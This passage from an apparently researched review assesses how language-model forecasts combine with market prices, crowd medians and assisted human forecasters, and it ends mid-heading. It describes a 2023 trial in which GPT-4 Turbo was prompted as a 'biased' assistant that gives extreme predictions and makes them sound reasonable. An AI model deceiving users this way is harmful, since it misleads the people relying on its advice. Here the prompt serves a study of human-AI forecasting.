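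Leakage through search remains possible there, though not on the scale of the Exa results. If searches had revealed most of the outcomes, the system would have beaten the price easily instead of trailing it by 0.015. It also scored about as well as the price on 64 markets that were still open when it made its forecasts. But much less leakage could produce a gain of 0.005. With a weight of 0.33 on the model, leaked answers to just over 3% of the forecasts would be enough if the price for each of those was 0.5, even if the model added nothing on the rest.

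## Experiments that show the model the crowd's forecast

The blends described so far use a formula to combine two finished forecasts. Researchers can instead put the crowd's forecast in the model's prompt and let the model set the weight it gets. This could work better than a fixed weight, because the model could stay close to the crowd on questions where it has little information and depart from it when it finds important news. But the model then has to estimate how reliable the crowd is compared with its own reasoning, and early models produced less accurate forecasts this way than a plain average did.

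### GPT-4 and Claude 2 revise their forecasts

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, studied 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. They collected the models' forecasts while the questions were open, so the models could not have seen the outcomes. In their first study, the median forecast of twelve language models scored 0.20, and the median human forecast, from a tournament with 925 participants, scored 0.19. The difference is not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference of up to about 0.08.

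The second study tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 could make use of the human forecast:

1. The model received a question along with long instructions on how good forecasters work. It answered with a range of probabilities, and the researchers took the midpoint as its forecast.
2. The researchers then told the model the human median and asked it to adjust its forecast as it saw fit. The prompt said that single forecasters rarely beat crowds but that crowds are sometimes wrong, and asked the model to balance the risk of ignoring the crowd against the risk of relying on it too much.
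3. The model gave a new range and explained how it had balanced these risks.

Each model did this three times per question, which produced 93 pairs of forecasts. Neither model had internet access, so the human median was the only new information.

| | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of first forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Score after seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average width of range, before | 17.8 points | 11.7 points |
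| Average width of range, after | 14.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Correlation between distance from the median and size of revision | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Score of a plain average of first forecast and human median | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Both models became significantly more accurate, by between 17% and 28% according to the researchers, although the rounded scores suggest slightly more for Claude. The models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the human median, and they gave narrower ranges afterwards. The researchers had predicted this narrowing for cases where the human median fell inside the model's first range, since agreement with a crowd is a reason to be more confident.

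The study had no control group in which a model reconsidered its forecast without seeing a number, or after seeing an arbitrary one. Some of the improvement could therefore come from reconsidering alone. It is also unclear from the revisions alone whether the models weighed the crowd's forecast or just moved towards whatever number was in the prompt.

The plain average is a better test of the models' judgment, and it beat both models' revised forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues added this comparison after seeing the data, though they had preregistered their other main tests (published the plan for them in advance). They also report the revised scores inconsistently. The scores in this comparison are 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude, each 0.01 better than in the main results, but the average is ahead of both sets.

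The evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-values of 0.011 and 0.001 suggest, because the tests treat all 93 pairs as independent even though three runs on the same question share an outcome and a human median. If three runs provide no more information than one, the GPT-4 result is no longer significant and the Claude result is borderline.

The comparison also leaves out the human median by itself, so it cannot show whether adding the models' forecasts improved accuracy. If the median alone scored 0.11, for instance, averaging it with either model's forecasts made it less accurate.

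### Why a model can do worse than an average

A model can move too little towards the crowd's forecast. The high correlations in the table don't rule this out, because a model that always moves a tenth of the way has a correlation of 1. The scores allow a rough estimate of how far the models moved. If the human median alone scored 0.12 and each model always moved the same share of the way towards it, the blend identity implies that GPT-4, with a revised score of 0.14, moved about a quarter of the way, and Claude, with 0.15, moved slightly more. With the alternative scores of 0.13 and 0.14, both moved about a third of the way. A plain average moves halfway. If the human median scored much worse than 0.12, the same scores could mean that the models moved too far.

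A model can also move by the right amount on average but vary it for no good reason. Let k be the share of the distance that it moves. If k varies from question to question in a way that has nothing to do with the forecasts or the outcomes, the expected score is worse than with a constant k by

variance of k × disagreement

Suppose the disagreement is 0.05. A model that adopts the crowd's forecast on half the questions and ignores it on the other half moves halfway to the crowd on average, but k has a variance of 0.25, which adds 0.0125 to the error. This cancels the gain from averaging, so the model does no better than if it had picked one of the two forecasts at random.

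Varying k helps only if the model moves further toward the crowd's forecast when the crowd is more likely to be right. This was difficult in the second study because the prompt gave the crowd's number but no reasons for it, and nothing about the track record of the crowd or the model. The model therefore had no way to distinguish a crowd with separate evidence from one that had relied on the same facts. A plain average doesn't account for this difference either, but it doesn't add random variation.

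Models have similar trouble combining forecasts from other models. When Alur and colleagues had a model merge ten forecasts, the result scored 0.1168, worse than the plain mean's 0.1140. Asking the model to select the best of the ten was worse still, at 0.1191. Their supervisor did better, at 0.1125, but it could run extra searches, and the system replaced the plain mean with the supervisor's revised forecast only when the supervisor reported high confidence in the change.

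### Market prices in ForecastBench prompts

ForecastBench has tested models with and without the crowd's forecast in the prompt. In its original 2024 results, the best model overall received market prices. But Alur and colleagues point out that on the 76 market questions, this model did worse than the price alone, scoring 0.109 against 0.096 (lower is better). Another model, which was best on the market questions but worse overall, also scored 0.096.

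If the first model's departures from the price were pure noise, their typical size was about 11 percentage points, the square root of the 0.013 gap. If they were larger, they contained some useful information, and mixing the model's answer with the price again could have beaten the price. A model can therefore forecast less accurately than the price in its prompt and still be of some use, although a copy of the price with random errors should get no weight, as explained earlier.

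Newer models have closed most of this gap but are not clearly ahead. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared leading ForecastBench entries with the crowd's forecast on up to 200 market questions from October and November 2025. All the entries used the crowd's forecast as a strong starting point. Murphy later revised the paper and renamed it *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. The first version scores forecasts by the average probability they gave to the correct outcome, times 100, so higher is better.

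On this index, the crowd's forecast scored 90.6. GPT-5, which received the crowd's forecast but had no search or other tools, scored 90.9. Cassi, a system that combines several models and adjusts them towards the crowd, scored 90.4. Two other entries covered only half of the questions. On those, Foresight-32B scored 0.6 points above the crowd and Grok 4.20 scored 2 points below it. Only Grok's difference from the crowd's score was statistically significant.

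Similar scores don't prove that the models copied the price, because departures from the price can improve a forecast about as often as they worsen it. The distance between the model's forecast and the price is a more direct measure. Alur and colleagues measured this distance for their own system on 1,750 markets still open in August 2025, with the price hidden. The mean squared difference was 0.091 without search and 0.052 with it, or typical differences of about 30 and 23 percentage points, respectively. Search brought the forecasts closer to the price, presumably because traders had read much of the same news. The differences were still large, so a model that stays within a few points of a price shown in its prompt is probably relying on it heavily.

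### The same price with and without search

The Bridgewater team also ran its forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench market questions in four ways, with and without search and with and without the price:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Price hidden | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Price in the prompt | 0.103 | 0.075 |

Showing the model the price improved its score by 11% without search and by 12% with search. Without search, the model still scored worse than the price alone (0.096), but with search it scored much better.

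The blend identity roughly indicates how well each version used the price. Without search, the average of the model's score and the price's is 0.106, so an equal blend would have beaten the 0.103 that the model achieved if the two forecasts typically differed by more than about 11 percentage points. They almost certainly did, given the 30-point difference on the open markets. Like GPT-4 and Claude 2, this model appears to have used the crowd's forecast less well than simple averaging would have.

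With search, the model scored 0.075. An equal blend of the two forecasts would have matched that only if they typically differed by about 25 points. If they differed by 23 points, as on the open markets, the blend would have scored about 0.078. The model with search therefore seems to have combined its evidence with the price about as well as an average would, and perhaps slightly better, though with 76 questions a difference of 0.003 could easily be luck. Search may have helped by giving the model news to compare with the price. Without search, the model had only old knowledge and could not tell why the price differed from its own estimate.

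Timing may also have helped the version with search. ForecastBench saves the crowd's forecast when it creates a question, typically ten days before forecasts are due, according to Murphy. If Alur and colleagues used these saved prices, their system could read ten days of news that traders had not seen when the prices were saved. Part of its lead over the price would then come from newer information, which the market may also have reflected by the due date.

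Showing models the market price also makes them harder to compare. Without the price, search improved the score by 0.031. Giving the price to the model without search closed 42% of that gap, although the model had become no better at forecasting. Alur and colleagues therefore warn against using scores obtained with the price to predict how models will do on questions without a market.

### Switching the crowd's forecast on and off

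Murphy's own system is the most detailed recent test. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can search the web and use other tools for up to ten steps. At each step, the model updates a structured summary of its current probability, the main evidence on each side and the open questions. The system does this five times per question and combines the results. Murphy can choose whether the prompt includes the crowd's forecast, either the market price or the Metaculus Community Prediction, as a starting point.

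In the first version of the paper, the system scored 87.0 on market questions without the crowd's forecast, well below the crowd's 90.6. Showing it the crowd's forecast raised its overall score by 1.7 points. The overall score also covers questions about data such as stock prices and temperatures, which have no crowd forecast, so the gain on market questions alone must have been larger. It was probably between three and five points, depending on how Murphy weighted the questions. That puts the system at roughly 90 to 92 on market questions, about level with the crowd or slightly ahead.

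The "off" setting may not have hidden prices completely, because a separate tool let the system look up the past 60 days of prices on Polymarket and Manifold. But a version with web search and none of these extra tools scored 87.8, so the price history doesn't seem to have helped. Murphy suggests the model may not know how to interpret it.

The full system scored 94.8, 4.2 points better than the crowd, and Murphy initially reported this as a significant improvement. Much of the lead seems to come from a final correction. It adjusts the system's probabilities with a curve that Murphy fitted to the other forecasts in the same test, with a separate shift for each platform. The crowd's forecasts did not get the same correction, so the comparison favours the system.

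The scoring rule is a bigger problem, because the naive score described at the start rewards exaggeration. Only about one in eight of Murphy's market questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster could have improved its score a lot just by rounding low probabilities down to zero.

In the revised paper, Murphy uses an index based on the square root of the average Brier score. When forecasters answer the same questions, this index ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. The system now scores 83.8 and the crowd 81.5, and the difference is no longer significant. These scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.026 for the system and 0.034 for the crowd.

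If real, a lead of 0.008 would still be larger than the gain from any of the blends described earlier. But over 200 questions it adds up to only 1.6 points of squared error. A price of 5% alone adds 0.9 points when the event happens, so two such surprises that the system forecast correctly would explain the whole lead. The system could also search about ten days of news from after the crowd's forecast. Leakage is possible too. In half of the test, a second language model flagged search results that affected 14 of the 76 questions on which the system had searched the web, though these were only 1.5% of the results it had read.

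Comparing the two versions of the paper also gives a check on the crowd's calibration. If a forecaster gives an event its true probability p, the expected distance between forecast and outcome is 2p(1 − p), which is twice the expected Brier score. The crowd's average distance was 0.094, but twice its Brier score was 0.068. Its probabilities were therefore probably too close to 50%, though some of this could be chance. The system's average distance was 0.052, exactly twice its Brier score of 0.026, as expected from calibrated forecasts. If Murphy scored the same forecasts in both versions, at least part of the system's lead probably comes from correcting an underconfident crowd, which a researcher could have done without a language model.

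### Starting from the price and adding evidence

A more formal way to use the crowd's forecast is to update it with Bayes' rule. This requires knowing, for each set of search results, how many times more likely those results would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. Adding the logarithm of this ratio to the log-odds of the crowd's forecast gives the log-odds of the updated forecast.

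Murphy tried this on 80 questions, starting from the market price if there was one and from 50% otherwise. Gemini Flash, a smaller model, rated from 0 to 10 how typical the search results would be in each case, and he used the two ratings to estimate the ratio. He also multiplied the total evidence by a factor α, and values of α below 1 reduce the evidence's influence.

The best values of α were between 0 and 0.35, depending on which information Flash received. Suppose the price is 30% and three searches each return results that are twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The forecast rises to 77% with full weight on the evidence (α = 1), but only to 47% with α = 0.35.

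The evidence needs such a low weight partly because search results overlap. A simple version of Bayes' rule counts three articles about the same announcement as three separate pieces of evidence, which they are not. When the starting point is a market price, traders have probably read the announcement too, and the price already reflects it. A model that adjusts the price in the direction of an old article is therefore counting that article again.

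Even with the best α, which Murphy chose on the same 80 questions, the formal method scored 65.7 on the revised index. The starting forecasts scored 63.1, and his usual system, which leaves the updating to the model's judgment, scored 70.4. Many of the questions come from data sources, so the result is weak evidence about market prices in particular. It does show that a formula is not always better than a model's judgment, especially when the formula, unlike a plain average, needs quantities that the model estimates badly.

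Murphy also tried mixing the crowd's forecast back in after the model had seen it. His rule averages the log-odds of the system's five runs with those of the crowd, and gives the crowd more weight when the runs disagree, which is a sign that the model is unsure. When he tuned the rule on ForecastBench, the best setting gave the crowd no extra weight.

The model may have already relied on the crowd enough. The test can't establish this, because the same setting also had to work for questions from data sources, where the rule mixed in a historical base rate instead of a crowd forecast. A rule tuned only on market questions might have given the market price some weight.

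## Randomised trials of people forecasting with a language model

People can also combine a language model's judgment with their own by consulting the model before they forecast. Someone who knows a subject well could use the model where it helps and ignore it elsewhere, which a fixed weight cannot do, but she could also trust it where it is wrong. In a trial with 991 participants, people with a capable assistant forecast much more accurately than people with a weak one, even when the capable assistant was instructed to give bad advice. Neither version of the capable assistant reliably improved the group's median forecast.

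### The 2023 trial

For *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected their forecasts on November 21, 2023. Everyone received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten most accurate won $100 each. The researchers used a random draw to discourage people from gambling on extreme forecasts, which can raise a person's chance of winning when only the very best forecasters get prizes.

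Participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, such as how many commercial flights would be in operation on the 31st. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots that looked alike:

- The superforecasting assistant was GPT-4 Turbo with instructions based on how superforecasters work. It had to start from similar past events, adjust for the current situation, weigh the arguments on each side, and give an estimate with a range.
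- The biased assistant was the same model, but its prompt described it as "a biased forecaster with a track record of terrible predictions". It had to take an extreme position, disregard base rates and contrary evidence, and make all this sound reasonable.
- The control group's chatbot was DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model with instructions not to give any forecasts.

Participants had to send at least one message to their chatbot. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it could offer background knowledge and reasoning but no recent news.

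The questions asked for numbers instead of probabilities, so the researchers measured absolute errors, not Brier scores. They limited the most extreme errors on each question, then divided all errors by the standard deviation of the control group's errors. A score of 1 is therefore an error of one standard deviation, and lower is better. They had planned to limit only the control group's errors, but did so for every group because a few extreme answers had made the groups' averages differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

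### How much the assistants helped

The control group's average score was 0.89 (lower is better). People with the superforecasting assistant averaged 0.68, an improvement of 0.21 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.28), or 24%. People with the biased assistant averaged 0.64, an improvement of 0.25 (0.17 to 0.32), or 28%. The difference between the two assistants was not significant.

The table also shows how far off each assistant was when the researchers gave it only the text of the question.

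| Question | Superforecasting assistant's own error | Biased assistant's own error | Control group | Superforecasting group | Biased group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | −6% | +13% | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
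| New AI papers in December | −55% | +322% | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble exchange rate | −15% | +70% | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The question about bitcoin's hash rate had an outsized effect. The hash rate measures the network's computing power, and Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people confused it with bitcoin's price in dollars. The median answer in the biased group was about 100,000 times higher and much closer to the truth. The superforecasting assistant's own answer was off by only half, so most people in its group either didn't get a similar number from it or didn't use it.

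Without this question, the superforecasting group scored 0.40, the biased group 0.47 and the control group 0.67. The first two groups improved on the control group by 41% and 29%, and the superforecasting assistant was significantly better than the biased one. The researchers decided on this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

The trial also used only six questions, and its reported intervals account for variation between participants but not between questions. If we treat the six questions as a sample of those the researchers might have asked, the 95% interval for the improvement is about 0.02 to 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and −0.02 to 0.51 with the biased one. The trial gives good evidence that both assistants helped on these questions, but much weaker evidence that they help with forecasting in general.

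Another weakness is that the researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or did not use their chatbot. They had planned this in advance, but removing people for what they did after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. For example, if the control group's weaker chatbot put off a different kind of participant, the people who remained in that group would differ from those in the other two.

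### Why bad advice could help

Good forecasting advice cannot be the whole explanation, because the biased assistant also helped. Talking to a capable chatbot may have made people think about each question for longer or in a more structured way. It may also have given them facts, such as roughly how many planes fly on a normal day. The trial can't fully separate these causes, because the control group's chatbot was a weaker model and also refused to give forecasts. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also notes that the trial does not isolate the mechanism.

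The pattern of errors suggests that information about rough magnitudes mattered a lot. Most of the biased group's advantage came from having fewer answers wrong enough to reach the limit on errors. On the flights question, the biased assistant's forecast was 46% too high, yet its users scored 0.03, which is almost perfect on this scale. If they used anything like its number, the 46% error barely affected their score, because the control group's extreme guesses had made the standard deviation so large. The scores therefore mostly show whether people avoided extreme errors, and a bad forecast is enough for that if it has the right order of magnitude.

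It is less clear why the biased group beat the superforecasting group on flights and the Dow Jones average, where the superforecasting assistant's own numbers were much better. Perhaps people are more likely to copy one confident number than an estimate surrounded by caveats. A better test would include a group whose GPT-4 Turbo assistant discusses the question but gives no numbers, a group that sees only the model's number, and a group with no assistant. Without this last group, the trial can't show that the superforecasting assistant was better than no assistant, although the researchers think the assistants are unlikely to have done harm overall.

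The trial also did not score forecasts made by GPT-4 Turbo alone, so we can't tell from it whether assisted people forecast better than the model would have.

### Skill and difficulty

Schoenegger and colleagues found that forecasts improved by almost exactly the same amount in the more and less skilled halves of their sample. The estimated differences in improvement between the halves were 0.004 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.001 with the biased one. The researchers had expected the less skilled half to gain more, as less skilled people often have when using language models for other kinds of work.

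But this was a weak test. The researchers measured skill with three quick yes-or-no questions, on gas prices, earthquakes and the Speaker of the US House, and by how well people predicted the average answer of the other participants. In the control group, the half that did better on this measure was only 0.06 more accurate on the main questions, which could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference in improvement between the two halves was also about 0.06, so a difference of around 0.12 could have gone undetected. That is more than half of the average improvement with the superforecasting assistant.

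The researchers also found no significant difference in how much the assistants helped on easy and hard questions. Participants had rated the refugee and bitcoin questions hardest. Without the bitcoin question, the biased assistant helped significantly less on hard questions, but the refugee question was then the only hard one, and the assistant's forecast for it was nearly six times the true number. This result probably reflects that one forecast more than difficulty.

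### What happened to the group's median

The researchers had predicted that assistance would make people's answers more alike and so harm the group's combined forecast. The table compares individuals' average scores with the medians, which the researchers calculated for each question and then averaged.

| | Control | Superforecasting | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
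| Medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Medians, without bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The superforecasting assistant improved individual scores by 0.21 but the median by only 0.03, and the researchers count that group as no different from the control. Extreme answers already have little effect on a median, so an assistant that mainly prevents them can improve it only slightly. Without the bitcoin question, the biased assistant made the median nearly twice as bad, though individuals still improved on average. It probably prevented some absurd answers but pulled most of the others in the wrong direction. Its own forecasts were too high on all six questions, and taking the median doesn't correct an error that most people share.

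These medians may not measure the crowd's accuracy. The researchers introduce them as a test of the group's median forecast, but then describe taking the median of "each dependent variable", which elsewhere in the paper means the error. The median error can be very different from the error of the median forecast. If the true number is 100 and half of the group says 80 while the other half says 120, the median forecast is exactly right but the median error is 20. If the researchers used median errors, the table shows that the biased assistant made the typical person less accurate on the other five questions, but it provides little evidence about crowds.

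### Shared errors in assisted crowds

Advice from a language model can improve a crowd's average forecast less than it improves its members' own forecasts, or even make the average worse. Suppose each person's forecast is typically 20 percentage points away from an event's true probability, the model's is typically 15 points away, and all these errors are unrelated. If everyone moves their forecast halfway towards the model's, the average squared distance from the true probability falls from 0.040 to 0.016 for each person. But for the average forecast of 100 people, it rises about fourteenfold, from 0.0004 to 0.0057, because people's own errors mostly cancel while half of the model's error remains in every forecast.

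Real crowds also share errors of their own, which a model may correct. If the 100 people also had a common error of 15 points, unrelated to the model's error, assistance would reduce the crowd's squared distance from 0.023 to 0.011. Assistance then works like an ordinary blend, except that nobody has chosen or measured the model's weight.

Blending a model's forecasts with those of people who have already used it would therefore count the model twice. If the model's best weight alongside an unassisted crowd is 0.2, but people have already moved their forecasts 30% of the way towards the model's, its best weight in the blend is about −0.14.

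Having people consult different models might not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation is shared luck, as explained earlier. But the Metaculus crowd's mean squared error was 0.084 and the models' were between 0.161 and 0.183, so bad luck can account for only about half of the models' squared errors. The models seem to share much of the rest. They may all have lacked the same news, and users with up-to-date information could partly correct for that.

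Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had picked up these errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the Metaculus crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than expected from its movement towards the outcome. With an adjustment for that movement, the crowd moved about 2% of the way to the models' forecasts (interval −3% to 7%). The test had little statistical power, and it used models released later than those people could have consulted at the time.

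There is some direct evidence from other tasks that advice can help individuals but harm a crowd. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fügener and colleagues that found this. Advice can also improve a crowd's judgment. In a cancer-diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), participants who had AI assistance on the first 15 cases made fewer common errors on the next 15, which they diagnosed without it. Their remaining errors were more varied, so their collective judgment improved. Participants seem to have learned from the assistant to avoid mistakes that many of them would otherwise have made.

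### A pilot with newer models

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people assisted by a model with the model alone, which the 2023 trial did not do. For the main study, Ming recruited 78 students and other adults in Berkeley and put them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions from a pool of 30 live Polymarket contracts, and then each member made an individual forecast. The contracts resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, so nobody could look up the outcomes.

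Ming later sorted the assisted forecasters into three types. "Automators" mostly adopted the model's answer, "Validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" went back and forth with it, questioning its reasoning and their own. The table gives their Brier scores.

| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
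| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| All assisted people | 42 | 0.136 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

On average, assistance barely improved people's forecasts, and assisted people did far worse than the models alone. The Automators would have done better to copy their model's stand-alone forecasts, since even the weakest model scored 0.071. The Validators did worse than they would have by forecasting 50% every time.

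Averaging an unaided person's forecast equally with a model's would also have scored better than the assisted people did. By the blend identity, this average can't score worse than the mean of the two individual scores, which is 0.101. The assisted people scored 0.136, and the models alone scored much better than 0.101.

Ming puts more emphasis on the Cyborgs, who scored better than each of the four models. She reports that they were more curious and intellectually humble than other assisted people, and better at taking another person's perspective. But there were only nine of them, and their lead over the models' average was not quite significant (p = 0.06). She writes that they matched or exceeded the market, but their average score was slightly worse than the market price's. It is also unclear whether whoever sorted people into types knew how accurate those people's forecasts had been.

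There are also reasons to doubt the data. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score of −0.005, but an average of squares can't be negative, so there was an error in the recording or the calculation. The scores of the 35 unaided people also have a standard deviation of only about 0.009. With ten questions each, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 0.03, even if each person's squared errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1 across questions. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger, preregistered one. She does not say that she assigned the teams at random.

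A separate group of 30 people in the pilot worked with a small model that asked questions but withheld answers. Those Ming would otherwise have expected to be Automators scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. This suggests that most people benefit from the model's answer rather than from being made to think, which fits the evidence from the 2023 trial. But the model was also one of the weakest, and people were not randomly assigned to it.

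*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) cites a business strategy experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which language models changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a decision but did not necessarily make their predictions more accurate, especially under time pressure.

### Advice compared with independent judgments

If people use advice badly, it may be better to collect their judgments before they see any. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with giving people AI advice, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting whether someone would be rearrested. In the approach without advice, a person and an AI system judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

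The independent version was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average. When the AI was right and the person had initially disagreed, people who received its advice switched to the correct answer only 34% of the time, while a second person working independently sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong and the person had initially been right, advised people kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person was right in only 47% of these cases. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so the first difference mattered more.

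The independent version needs a second person to break ties in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and some of its advantage may come from this extra judgment. The decisions are also yes-or-no, and most are not about future events. A probability forecast does not need a tiebreaker, because a researcher can average the two numbers.

### The wider evidence on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They counted a combination as successful only if people with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone. A blend of forecasts has to meet the same standard, which is much harder than beating unaided people. The 2023 trial tested neither standard, because it compared people who had a capable assistant with people who had a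 weak one.

On average, the combinations did significantly worse than people or the AI alone, whichever was better, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school. They did better when people alone outperformed the AI, and on tasks that involved creating content. Ming's pilot fits this pattern, since the models were much more accurate than her unaided participants and most people who used a model did worse than the models alone. Neither forecasting study tested superforecasters, who would have had more to add.

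Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis also gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A 2026 reanalysis of the same research, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants the correct answers as they went along. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also received this feedback and with losses otherwise. Forecasters usually have to wait for feedback. In the 2023 trial, participants answered all six questions more than five weeks before the outcomes were known, so they had no opportunity to discover that their assistant's advice was bad.

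## Live tournaments and trading

Tests on questions that are still open avoid leaked outcomes, an advantage Metaculus (2026) lists for FutureEval, its live benchmark for language models. Most live contests, however, only rank the forecasters. A ranking shows whether the models or the humans are more accurate, but whether a blend would beat both also depends on how much their forecasts differ.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

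In each FutureEval season with a human comparison, Metaculus sets a team of professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, against the ten best bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals and the bots forecast the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them. It chose the bot team by performance on other questions, so luck on these 99 did not affect which bots were chosen.

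For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). For example, the bots score −9.5 if their forecast was 60% and the professionals' was 66%. A negative average means the professionals were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
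| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and the interval in the table is calculated from its reported p-value of 0.935. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the shortfall was 0.3%. But that summer's interval is wide, so the professionals could be several points better or worse than the bots.

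Individual professionals kept a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts seems to help the bots more than the professionals, perhaps because the professionals could see each other's forecasts. Each professional's forecast may already have reflected much of what the group knew, leaving less for a median to improve. But adding more bots doesn't always help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the top ten.

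### What a mixed team would have scored

Metaculus tested bot teams of many sizes in its spring analysis but did not publish a score for a team that mixed bots and professionals. The published scores allow a rough estimate. If the bots score h against the professionals on a question, the average of the two teams' probabilities scores h/2 against the professionals, plus a bonus for disagreement of at most h²/800. In the example of 60% and 66%, this is −4.8 plus 0.1, or −4.7.

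The average of h² follows from the width of the confidence interval and the number of questions:

| Season | Half the bots' score | Largest possible bonus | Equal average against professionals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | −10.0 | 2.7 | −7.3 |
| Spring 2026 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

These figures assume that Metaculus scores numeric questions by the same formula, and the summer row also assumes about 100 questions. In 2025, an equal average would have scored much worse than the professionals alone. In spring 2026, it would still have scored slightly worse even though the bots were nearly as good as the professionals, because the two teams' forecasts had also become more similar. In summer, the average might have scored about a point higher than the professionals, which means giving the actual outcome roughly 1% more probability. But if the bots'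 true score that season was −6 and the teams disagreed just as much, the average would have scored almost two points lower than the professionals.

When two forecasters are exactly equally accurate, any disagreement between them makes the equal-weight average of their forecasts more accurate than either one, but the gain can be very small. If each has a Brier score of 0.10 and they typically differ by 5 percentage points, their average scores 0.0994. If they typically differ by 20 points, it scores 0.09.

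On whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the professionals forecast 78% and the bots forecast 20%. He did not attend. Metaculus explains that the professionals relied too much on his attendance in the previous two years and his association with Donald Trump, while the bots gave more weight to the lack of any announced plan. The average of the two forecasts, 49%, would have scored 0.24, compared with 0.61 for the professionals and 0.04 for the bots. Blending helps in such disagreements only if the professionals are right in enough of the other cases.

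Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts on political questions by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI companies, but publishing them side by side is not enough to test a blend. It gives no average of the human and model forecasts, and their dates differ. One company's forecasts are from June 16, the experts had until July 27, and the Metaculus forecasts are from August 11.

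### The Metaculus Cup

On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people took third and fourth place. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with professionals. Anyone can enter, so the human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters, and a single winner among hundreds may have been lucky. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such results as "more like exhibition results" in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Entrants can also see the Community Prediction once Metaculus reveals it, so a bot may do well partly by following the crowd.

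### Parity on ForecastBench

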